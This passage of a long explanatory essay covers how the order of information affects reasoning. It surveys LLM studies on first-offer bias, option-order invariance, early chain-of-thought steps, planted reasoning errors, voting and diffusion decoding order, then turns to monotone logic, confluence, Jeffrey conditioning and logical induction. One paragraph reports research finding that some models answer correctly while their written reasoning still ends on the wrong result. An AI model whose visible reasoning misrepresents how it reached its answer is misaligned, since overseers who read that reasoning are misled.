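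A purchasing agent also has to deal with offers arriving at different times. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, such agents favoured the first offer they received. This could be because the agent accepts an offer before the others arrive, as with the travel program's stopping rule, or because it sees all the offers and gives the first one too much weight. Waiting for every offer would prevent early acceptance, but the agent could still overweight the first offer.

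### Facts that arrive over several turns

People often give a chatbot their requirements bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) imitates this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces and revealing at most one per turn. One experiment split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Both models' best results were slightly worse, and the models became much less reliable from one attempt to the next. Two pieces were enough to cause this, and more pieces made little difference. The models were reliable only when they received all the information at once.

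This is evidence about when facts arrive, not about their order, because the experiment didn't compare two orderings of the same facts. The model also replies between turns, so any premature answer becomes part of what it reads next, which may matter more than how the text is arranged. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shows that models can still extract the answer from a finished chain of reasoning when its lines are shuffled, but a model that is still writing its own steps has no finished chain to read.

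### Making a model indifferent to order

The surest method is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so nobody can do this for a long list.

A method that takes less compute is to rotate the list so that each of the 20 options comes first once, then average over the 20 versions. Every option then occupies every position, but it keeps mostly the same neighbours, and the starting order determines which 20 versions the model is given. Rotation cut the share of GPT-6 Luna's answers that changed from 13.2% to 6.6%.

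Huang and colleagues remove the rest with a method called Runoff:

1. Ask the model about each option separately. The order of the list can't affect these answers.
2. Keep the options with the highest scores, usually three or four, and rank them by score.
3. Show the model only these options, in every rotation of that ranking, and average the results.

None of these steps depends on the original order. With Runoff, shuffling changed none of GPT-6 Luna's answers. Luna's accuracy was 77.0% with Runoff, compared with 75.4% with a single list and 77.2% with rotation. Two other commercial models still changed about 1% of their answers, because they can respond differently to identical requests.

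Runoff takes more time than asking once, but with many options it takes less than rotation. With 20 options and four finalists, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 options instead of 20² = 400. In the banking task, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with rotation. With only a few options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation.

Runoff can also lower accuracy, because its first step sometimes eliminates the right answer. For Gemma 4 12B, average accuracy was 72.2% with Runoff, 73.0% with a single list and 73.8% with rotation. Runoff trailed rotation by the most on questions that require reasoning.

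Sorting the finalists by score and asking once would also remove the effect of the original order, but the model's preference for certain positions would then always help the same finalist. Accuracy with this approach was 67.3% over the two open models in the main test, compared with 69.0% for the full method. Other researchers have changed the model itself to process each option in isolation, as if all the options were in the same position. Huang and colleagues note that this tends to lower accuracy because the model can no longer compare the options.

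They also tried Runoff in an agent that operates a computer by choosing each action from a list. With one model, the agent completed 27 of 316 tasks using Runoff and 21 without it. With a smaller model, it completed 14 of the same tasks using Runoff and 9 without it. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

Runoff works for options because a model can judge each option separately. Premises are harder to judge separately, since a rule that looks irrelevant by itself may be essential to the proof. It is still possible to average over several orders or to train a model on many versions of the same problem.

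Jiang and Zhai tried such training on Qwen3.5-9B. They showed it each problem in four versions, some reshuffled and some reworded, and rewarded correct answers. They then tested it on the "in front of" problems, whose wording it had not seen in training. Agreement between answers to the original and altered prompts rose from 57.3% to 73.3%, while agreement between two answers to the same prompt rose from 64.8% to 93.7%. A larger share of the remaining inconsistency therefore came from how the problem was presented. An extra reward for giving the same answer to every version added 1.8 points of agreement in one training run and 0.2 in another, less than the usual difference between two runs.

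## Does the order of a language model's own reasoning steps fix its answer?

A language model that reasons in writing also creates its own order of information, because it reads each step before writing the next. An early step can determine the answer, especially when the model's answers vary between attempts. On problems it solves reliably, a reasoning model (one trained to work at length before answering) usually recovers from errors in its reasoning, even those someone planted.

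### How a step becomes input

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then repeats this with the longer text. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a whole text is

> P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × P(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) × …

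where every factor also depends on the prompt. In a chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, the answer comes last. Its probability therefore depends on every step before it.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the current British head of state. The model might start with "The current year is" and continue with either 2021 or 2024. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it writes 2021. Before it picks a year, the chance that it will answer "Queen Elizabeth" is about 30%. Once it has written 2021, that chance is close to 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

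The formula doesn't require early steps to have this lasting effect. After "2021", a model could give a high probability to "Wait, that's out of date". *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised model that draws a hypothesis first and is then unlikely to write anything that contradicts it. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real models behave like this.

### Finding the steps where answers diverge

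Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, now long obsolete, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model first answered each question once. At every token of that answer, the researchers tried each alternative token that had at least a 5% probability, up to ten of them, and had the model finish the text 30 times from each one. This took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical test to look for points where the distribution of final answers suddenly changed.

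It found at least one such point in 63% of questions about joining letters, 43% of general exam questions and 27% of school maths problems, but in none of the questions about coin flips. One question depended on the name of an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". After that, the model was almost certain to answer Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

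Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did something similar with whole sentences in *Thought Anchors*, using a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each sentence in 20 chains of thought, they had the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting runs from the second set only if the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant something different.

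Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers most. Calculations changed them less, probably because the plan had already determined which calculation came next.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which needs 19 bits. The model noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, checked its arithmetic, and found that it had counted a leading zero.

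The decision to recheck the early mistake therefore largely determined the answer, while the mistake itself did not. Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Single steps probably matter less on problems that the model almost always gets right or wrong.

### Planting an early error

Testing whether early errors cause wrong answers requires planting them. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct solution to a competition problem and removed the sentences that stated the answer. They put the rest at the start of a new chain of thought, followed by the word "Alternatively". In a second version, they also changed any remaining instances of the correct answer by 1 or 10.

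| Model | Accuracy after the correct start | Accuracy after the altered start |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

These drops exaggerate the effect of an ordinary early mistake, because the altered text is a complete solution with a wrong result, which is more persuasive than a single bad step. The correct version also helps the model, so its accuracy there is higher than it would be without that help.

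A second test used faulty beginnings that a model had written itself. Liao and colleagues kept only those from which two smaller models had failed to recover, which left 53 problems. Most of the eight models they tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch, a difference of two to six answers. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did not score lower.

### When reasoning models recover

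A much larger experiment found that models usually recover when their reasoning is altered. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight reasoning models and interrupted them at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They made seven kinds of change, such as adding a wrong step, inventing a mathematical fact or inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued each altered chain eight times, and the chain counted as robust if at least five of the answers were correct.

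Most models were robust to nearly all the changes. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The strongest models were still right more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The two experiments used different problems, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the results of Liao and colleagues. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had already solved, so an interrupted model could usually solve the problem again. Liao and colleagues used harder competition problems, and their planted text argued for a specific wrong answer. An early step seems to matter most when the model cannot reliably recover the right answer.

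Models often recovered by writing something like "Wait, that's not quite right". Normally, about 15% of the sentences in a chain expressed doubt, and this share rose just after the chain was changed. When another model paraphrased the chain without changing its content, the share fell to about 7% and stayed low as the original model continued reasoning. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false statements. So the wording of earlier steps can affect the answer even when their content and order stay the same.

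Adding the word "Wait" after a change helped somewhat. On logic problems interrupted 10% of the way through, it raised the share of robust chains by 20.5 points when the change was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 0.6 to 3.2 points for the other changes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports a similar effect in four open-weight models trained to follow instructions. Markers of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

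Some models recover from an error in their reasoning without writing out a correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning. On school maths problems, Qwen3-4B openly corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of cases. Three DeepSeek-R1 models did so in fewer than 6%. In 55% to 78% of cases, however, they gave the correct answer after a chain that still ended with the wrong one. Reading such a chain would give a false idea of how the model reached its answer.

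Models were much worse at overcoming their own errors. When DeepSeek-R1-8B reasoned without interference, 17.5% of its chains on school maths ended with a wrong result, and it still answered correctly after only about one in nine of these. The other models recovered less often. These figures leave out errors that a model corrected before the chain ended, but they suggest that planted errors are easier to overcome than natural ones. Unlike a natural error, a planted one contradicts what the model would otherwise have written.

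### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, after which the answer stayed the same. On average, this jump came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b and 13% to 23% in Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task. The models often went on to question and recheck their answers but hardly ever changed them.

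When a fifth of the numbers after this point were changed, gpt-oss-20b's answer stayed the same 95% of the time, compared with 61% when the changes came before it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, with the earlier changes, the model also lost the rest of its chain and had to answer immediately, so it had no chance to recover.

The jump can also come later than the step that decided the answer. In the problem about binary digits, the decision to convert the number led the model to 19 bits, but it couldn't have given that answer until it had done the calculation. Cutting the chain off right after the decision therefore doesn't show how important the decision was.

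### Stating the conclusion before the reasons

If early text shapes what follows, a model that has to answer first might use the rest of its text to defend that answer. Heejin Jo tested this with one question: should someone who wants a clean car walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a ten-line prompt with instructions to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo then put the same instructions inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long and included the instruction to "lead with specifics". The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. Its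 extended thinking mode was off throughout.

Jo attributes the error to the model stating its conclusion before its reasons. In a separate manual test, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk", then reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

This is weak evidence for the explanation. The long prompt also added a persona, a limit of about 60 words and many other rules, and no trial changed only the order. With the worse profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be there. If the model had stated its conclusion too early and then reasoned well, some answers should have mentioned this. In the manual test, the model also changed its answer, so its first sentence had not fixed its final recommendation.

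A follow-up, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that putting the reasons first doesn't always help. Jo gave the question to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With the ten-line prompt that had worked perfectly on Claude, the model recommended walking in all 40 sampled trials, half of them in thinking mode. Across five prompts, its error rate in thinking mode was still 85% to 100%.

Qwen3-8B's internal state may have favoured "walk" before the model wrote any answer. Jo read that state just before the recommendation, using a second model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. The second model's output was "walk" in 15 of 22 trials (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated texts. Those 15 trials included five of the six in which Qwen3-8B went on to recommend "drive". Jo calls this result preliminary.

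*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models without special training in reasoning. Their internal state before the chain of thought began often predicted their final answer, and altering that state could change the answer. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, these predictions were much less accurate on most tasks, and altering the state had almost no effect. The steps therefore probably matter more in reasoning models, while in other models the chain may partly justify an answer the model was already likely to give.

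### Several chains and a vote

A simple way to depend less on any one chain of reasoning is to sample many and take the most common answer. Any chain may contain a mistake, but chains with mistakes often lead to different answers, while sound chains lead to the same one.

With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer that the model gives most often. This removes most of the luck in which path a single chain takes, but the most common answer may be wrong. Suppose a model answers the car-wash question correctly 15% of the time and otherwise says "walk". The chance that at least three of five independent samples say "drive" is

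> 10 × 0.15³ × 0.85² + 5 × 0.15⁴ × 0.85 + 0.15⁵ ≈ 2.7%

so voting makes this model worse. The samples are independent, in that no chain reads another, but they all come from the same model and the same prompt. Scalena and colleagues found that separate chains by gpt-oss-20b even shared most of their temporary wrong guesses. For a typical pair of chains on the same maths problem, 71% of the guesses that appeared in either chain appeared in both.

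Sampling whole chains also takes many tokens. Liao and colleagues generated only the first 512 tokens of 64 chains, had another model score these beginnings, and finished the 16 that scored best. This used less than 30% of the tokens of a full vote. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with the full vote for three of the four models, and for the largest it was 70.1% compared with 70.2%. So the beginning of a chain can be enough to judge whether it is worth finishing, at least for a scorer trained on mathematics.

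### Writing in another order

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. The most common type starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, anywhere in the text, until none are left. It could fill in an answer before the reasons that precede it on the page. The order matters because each word it fills in helps determine the words it fills in later.

*Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several orders in LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the model's accuracy on school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH500), a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown) and programming (HumanEval), averaged over four text lengths.

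| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 54.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 21.1% |
| Left to right | 62.3% | 26.0% | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| Most confident words first | 67.0% | 29.0% | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| Most confident words first, with a vote | 70.7% | 29.7% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Search over orders and words | 70.1% | 32.8% | 28.4% | 27.4% |

The model usually did best on a single attempt when it first filled in the words it was most confident about, except in programming. But this order also made its attempts more alike. With 256 attempts at each competition problem, the model solved only about 40% of the problems at least once in this order, compared with about 80% in a random order or from left to right. An order that seems sensible can therefore keep a model from finding answers it would reach in another order.

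The search in the last row, called Order-Token Search, tries several orders at once:

1. Keep several partly filled texts.
2. Continue each one in different ways, varying both which blanks to fill and which words to put there.
3. Hide the newly filled words again and measure how probable the model finds them, given the rest of the text it predicts.
4. Keep the texts with the highest total scores and repeat.

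On Countdown, this search reached 29.3%, compared with 19.9% for a vote among left-to-right samples and 18.4% for a vote among random-order samples, with about the same amount of computing. On school maths, a vote did slightly better than the search. Because the search relies on the model's own probabilities, it will not remove a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability.

### How far the comparison with proof search goes

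A model that settles on an early answer resembles an agent that stops searching and acts on the first proof it finds, but the model keeps writing and may change its answer. This makes it more like the agent that keeps revising its choice, except that the model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A sentence in a language model's chain of thought can make a correct next step less likely. A proof-based agent, by contrast, loses little besides time by proving something early, because everything that was provable remains provable and the agent can use the new result as well.

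More importantly, nobody checks an ordinary chain of thought for validity. A sound proof system never reaches a false statement, whatever order it searches in, but the order of a language model's steps can determine whether its answer is true. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes when a model settles on its answer from whether the written premises entail that answer. A chain that stops as soon as the model settles on its answer can still be invalid.

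Some systems add a program that checks the model's steps. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a model learns to solve problems such as Sudoku and to signal when to backtrack. The surrounding program then deletes the text after an earlier step and inserts a short note on what went wrong, including the checker's reason, so most of the failed attempt can no longer influence what the model writes next. This brings the model closer to a proof search, but only for problems where a program can check the steps.

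Parallel sampling resembles dovetailing because no chain has to wait for another to finish. But a fair search eventually reaches every proof, while a fixed number of samples may miss the right answer. If each sample has a chance q of containing the right answer, k samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, which is about 53% for q = 1% and k = 64. Even unlimited sampling may not be enough, because many systems never pick very unlikely tokens. Liao and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, so some chains could never appear.

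Another difference is that voting discards a correct answer that appears only once among 64 samples, while a proof-based agent can accept a valid proof it finds only once, because it can check the proof. If a program can check the answers, there is no need for a vote, and sampling becomes much more like a proof search.

The resemblance is weakest for self-fulfilling effects. A model that writes "Short answer: Walk" becomes more likely to recommend walking, but ordinary conditional probability explains this without Löb's theorem. The model doesn't act on a proof about its own behaviour, and a later "Wait" can reverse the effect, which can't happen to a proved theorem. What the model writes also doesn't change whether the car needs to be at the car wash. None of these experiments tested whether a Löbian argument about itself could mislead a language model.

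Some conclusions do carry over from proof-based agents, and others don't:

- **Valid steps are not enough to make a choice independent of order.** The travel program made no mistakes, but it chose whichever journey it first proved good enough. A language model with perfectly checked steps and the same stopping rule would do the same, because the argument depends only on the rule.
- **The 5-and-10 problem does not predict that a language model will take the five.** The derivation needs an agent that acts on proofs in a system that can reason about the agent's own code. For the same reason, the theorems about the chicken rule don't show that a similar instruction in a prompt would help.
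- **Recovery from planted errors is no evidence of protection against spurious proofs.** Models recover by rejecting a false or irrelevant step. A spurious proof has no such step, so an agent could check every line and still take the worse action.

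## What makes a conclusion the same in every order?

The travel program's owner may go by train or by coach depending on what the program looks up first, even though it deduces nothing false and its timetable never changes. Other procedures give the same result in every order, and mathematicians can often prove that they do. The condition they need to check depends on whether the result is a set of conclusions, a final state or a probability.

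### When new facts never cancel old conclusions

Mathematical deduction is monotone, which means that whatever follows from some facts still follows after we add more. Suppose we tell a program about direct trains from A to B, B to C and C to D, and give it one rule: if x connects to y and y connects to z, then x connects to z. It will derive that A connects to D in whatever order we tell it about the trains.

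With monotone rules, every fair order leads to the same total set of conclusions. Any conclusion reached in one order depends on finitely many facts and steps. Any other fair order eventually gets to those facts and steps, and nothing the program concludes in the meantime can block them, so it reaches the same conclusion, though perhaps much later.

The program could also have the rule "if you know of no connection from A to D, book a taxi". It would then book a taxi if it applied this rule before it received the fact about the train from C to D, but not if it applied the rule afterwards. This rule is not monotone, because a new fact can remove the reason for the taxi.

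Default rules, such as "birds fly", have the same weakness. The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A program can apply a default unless the conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted. If it applies the Quaker default first, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the Republican default. If it applies the Republican default first, it concludes the opposite. Either way, it reaches what logicians call an extension, a consistent set of beliefs to which it can apply no further default.

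A more cautious program could work out both extensions and accept only the conclusions they share. It would reach no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, but the order of the defaults would no longer matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes a similar method for contradictory premises. It accepts a conclusion if it follows from every consistent selection of premises to which no other premise can be added without contradiction. A new premise can still cancel such a conclusion, so the method isn't monotone. This shows that monotonicity, though enough to make order irrelevant, isn't necessary.

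Monotonicity also matters when several computers share a task and their messages arrive in unpredictable orders. The computers can coordinate by waiting for one another until they agree. Under the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), as given in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025), a problem has a consistent solution without coordination if and only if the problem is monotone.

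For example, suppose the computers store objects that refer to one another, and nobody removes a reference. Once a computer finds a chain of references leading to an object, no later message can make that object unreachable, so the computers can list reachable objects without waiting. Deleting unreachable objects, called garbage collection, isn't monotone, because a message still on its way may contain a reference that makes one of them reachable. The computers therefore have to coordinate before they delete anything.

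*Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) contains an early proof that computers can answer only monotone queries without coordination. According to *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014), this half of the theorem fails when computers broadcast their messages in synchronised rounds, presumably because the end of a round shows that no more messages are on their way. The theorem also doesn't show programmers how to write a monotone program, a practical limitation noted in *Keeping CALM* (2019).

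### Confluence and Newman's lemma

Monotone rules only add conclusions. Many procedures also delete or replace things, and confluence is the useful condition for these procedures. A system is confluent if, whenever different sequences of steps lead from one state to b and to c, zero or more further steps can lead from both b and c to a common state d. Such a system has at most one final state for each starting point. If b and c are both final, no step leads away from either, so b, c and d must be the same state.

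Here is a system with three rules. A bag contains black and white counters. At each turn, a player takes out any two of them and puts one back:

1. If both are white, the player puts back a black counter.
2. If both are black, the player puts back a black counter.
3. If there is one of each, the player puts back a white counter.

The bag loses one counter per turn, so the game ends with a single counter. Suppose it starts with two white counters and one black one. If the player draws the two white ones first, two black ones remain. If the player draws one of each first, two white ones remain. In both cases, drawing the remaining two leaves a black counter.

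Checking every sequence of draws would be impractical for a large bag, but Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes this unnecessary. It states that a system that always terminates is confluent if it is locally confluent, which means that any two *single* steps from the same state can be continued to a common state.

Any two different draws from the bag share either one counter or none. If they share none, the player can make both draws in either order with the same result. If they share one, they involve only three counters, so there are few cases to check. Two white and one black always leave black, as we just saw, and one white and two black always leave white. With three of the same colour, it makes no difference which two the player draws. The bag is therefore confluent, however many counters it holds.

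The proof of the lemma is short:

1. Suppose some states have more than one possible final state. Call these states ambiguous. Because the system terminates, there is an ambiguous state s from which no step leads to another ambiguous state.
2. Let b and c be two different final states of s. The route to b starts with a step to some state b₁, and the route to c with a step to some state c₁.
3. By local confluence, b₁ and c₁ can both be continued to a common state, and from there to a final state e.
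4. Neither b₁ nor c₁ is ambiguous, so e must equal both b and c. But b and c are different, which is a contradiction.

If rule 2 is changed so that two black counters leave a white one, the game still terminates, but its result depends on the draws. When the game again starts with two white counters and one black one, drawing the two white ones first leaves two black ones, which then leave a white one. Drawing one of each first leaves two white ones, which then leave a black one.

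The lemma also fails without termination. Suppose a traveller can walk back and forth between a railway station and a bus stop as often as he likes, and can leave by train from the station or by coach from the bus stop. This is locally confluent, because after walking from one to the other he can still walk back and take the train or coach he could have taken first. But he can end up on either the train or the coach, and no further steps lead from those two outcomes to a common state.

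### The same final state with different actions

Confluence guarantees the same final state but not the same behaviour along the way. Many databases have rules that run automatically when the data change. In 1995 Alexander Aiken, Joseph Hellerstein and Jennifer Widom warned that processing such rules "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer", as quoted in *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules*. They looked for ways to check in advance whether a set of rules always terminates, always produces the same final database, and always produces the same visible actions, such as messages to users.

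Suppose a shop has five bicycles in stock. One rule subtracts three that customers have bought, and another adds four that have just arrived. A third rule alerts the manager as soon as the stock falls below three. The database ends with six bicycles whichever of the first two rules runs first. But if the sales rule runs first, the stock falls to two and the manager gets an alert, which can't be unsent when the delivery is added. If the delivery rule runs first, the stock rises to nine and then falls to six, so there is no alert.

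### Updating on certain and uncertain evidence

A drawer holds ten scarves: one green wool, two green cotton, three blue cotton and four blue wool. Somebody takes one at random. In Bayesian conditioning, we respond to a new fact by discarding the possibilities it excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

Suppose we learn that the scarf isn't green wool, which leaves nine possible scarves, and then that it isn't blue wool, which leaves five. If we learn the same facts in the opposite order, six scarves are left and then the same five. Three of the five are blue, so the probability of blue is 60% either way. In general, conditioning on E and then F gives every statement A the probability p(A given E and F). Conditioning on F and then E gives the same probability, because "F and E" means the same as "E and F".

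Evidence is often less certain than this. A glimpse in poor light may make green more likely without settling the colour. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. We first choose new probabilities e₁, …, eₙ for the possibilities E₁, …, Eₙ that the evidence is directly about, such as green and blue. We then keep all probabilities *within* each possibility as they were:

> q(A) = e₁ × p(A given E₁) + … + eₙ × p(A given Eₙ)

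With Jeffrey's rule, the order can matter. The probabilities for the scarves are the same as in an example of Jeffrey's that Wagner corrects and extends in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. Suppose we set the probability of green to 50% after a glimpse of the scarf, and the probability of wool to 50% after touching it through gloves.

| Updates so far | Green wool | Green cotton | Blue cotton | Blue wool |
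|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Glimpse | 16.7% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| Glimpse, then touch | 18.4% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 31.6% |
| Touch | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Touch, then glimpse | 16.7% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 28.6% |

If the glimpse comes first, we end with a 48.9% probability of green and a 50% probability of wool. If the touch comes first, we end with 50% for green and 45.2% for wool. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates give the same result in either order only if neither changes the probabilities the other sets. Here the touch sets the probability of wool to 50%, and a later glimpse lowers it to 45.2%.

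Some philosophers considered this a defect in Jeffrey's rule. The usual reply is that the two sequences describe different evidence. After the glimpse, the touch raised the probability of wool from 45.2% to 50%, so the scarf must have felt slightly more like wool than cotton. When the touch came first, it left the probability at 50%, so the scarf must have felt neutral. Rudolf Carnap had pointed out to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that the new probabilities reflect what we already knew as well as the latest experience.

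In 1978 Hartry Field found a way to separate the new evidence from the old. His method uses the Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds. In the sequence that starts with the glimpse, the odds of green to blue go from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 7/3. The touch then changes the odds of wool to cotton from 19:23 to 1:1, a factor of 23/19. If we start with the touch instead and apply the same factor, the probability of wool rises from 50% to 54.8%. Applying the factor of 7/3 for the glimpse then gives exactly the probabilities in the "Glimpse, then touch" row. Wagner states that equal Bayes factors guarantee the same result and that, under mild conditions, nothing else does.

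The calculation has to use odds. Jeffrey tried instead to keep the ratio of new to old *probabilities* the same. For the touch, these ratios are 21/19 for wool and 21/23 for cotton. Multiplying the original 50% and 50% by these ratios gives 55.3% and 45.7%, which add up to more than 100%.

Field interpreted his numbers as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the same glimpse would then push the probability of green towards 100%, although we learn nothing new from the tenth glimpse. Wagner answers that Field's mathematics doesn't depend on this interpretation. *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange 2000) defends Jeffrey's rule by examining the experiences themselves. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) summarises Lange's argument as the claim that reversing the sequence of new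 probabilities doesn't reverse the experiences that led to them.

The reply seems right to me, but it requires the reasoner to know how strongly each experience supports each possibility. A program that records only "wool: 50%" after a touch loses this information, so the order of its experiences will affect its later beliefs.

### When the evidence is an endless list of theorems

Bayesian conditioning on any finite set of facts gives the same result in every order. But an agent that learns mathematics never stops receiving theorems, and two orders of the same infinite list may never cover the same finite set at the same step. The agent's beliefs can then develop very differently depending on the order.

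*All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains how someone who reveals only true theorems can push such an agent's beliefs up and down forever. The simplest argument, mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, concerns an agent whose probabilities can be computed by a program, respect the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", and are above zero for every theorem. Let S be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

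1. There is a theorem T that the agent considers at most 50% likely given S. Otherwise, a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking which ones the agent considers more than 50% likely given S, and no program can separate them.
2. "If S, then T" is also a theorem, because T is.
3. When the agent conditions on "if S, then T", it discards the cases in which S is true and T is false. This removes at least half of the probability of S and none of the probability of not-S, so the odds of S fall by at least half.

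If S starts at 50%, one such theorem lowers its probability to 33% or less, and a second lowers it to 20% or less. Theorems of the form "if not-S, then T" raise it again in the same way. The main concern in the post is that an agent might mislead *itself* this way by happening to look for proofs in a bad order.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a Bayesian agent, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids the problem. The agent treats theorems as if they were sentences drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with any that contradict earlier ones skipped. When it learns a theorem, it conditions on that sentence having been drawn next, not only on its being true. An undecided sentence could always be drawn next, so its probability never falls below the chance of drawing it. For the same reason, its probability never rises above one minus the chance of drawing its negation. The agent's beliefs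 converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences it eventually learns, not on their order.

Logical induction is a different approach, which a comment under *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* describes as untrollable but not exactly Bayesian. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a reasoner that gives every sentence a probability and revises it each day. The reasoner receives theorems from a "deductive process", a computable sequence of finite sets in which each set contains all the earlier ones. On day n, for example, the set might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Any other computable order is allowed, as long as the sets together rule out exactly what PA rules out.

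The definition of a logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. If S has a probability of 70%, a share in S costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if S is true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process.

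This explains why trolling fails. If the price of S kept swinging between 30 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 30 and sell at 60 again and again. Even if a troll read yesterday's prices before choosing today's theorem, its choices would form a computable sequence, so the guarantee would still apply.

For every logical inductor over PA, whatever the order of the theorems:

- The price of each sentence converges.
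- The limits form a consistent probability distribution, with 100% for every theorem and 0% for every refutable sentence.
- If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar, even if its proof arrives much later.
- A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as "PA is consistent", has a limit strictly between 0% and 100%.

The limit for an undecidable sentence can't be 0%. Suppose its price fell towards zero. A trader could spend 50 cents on one share when the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar, but it would collect an unlimited number of shares. Since PA can never rule out that these shares will pay, the trader would exploit the market.

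These guarantees do little to constrain prices on any particular day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is one. No program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price will take to stay above, say, 99 cents, because we could then use that program to decide which sentences are provable. An agent that has to act by a deadline may therefore hold different beliefs depending on the order in which it discovered the facts.

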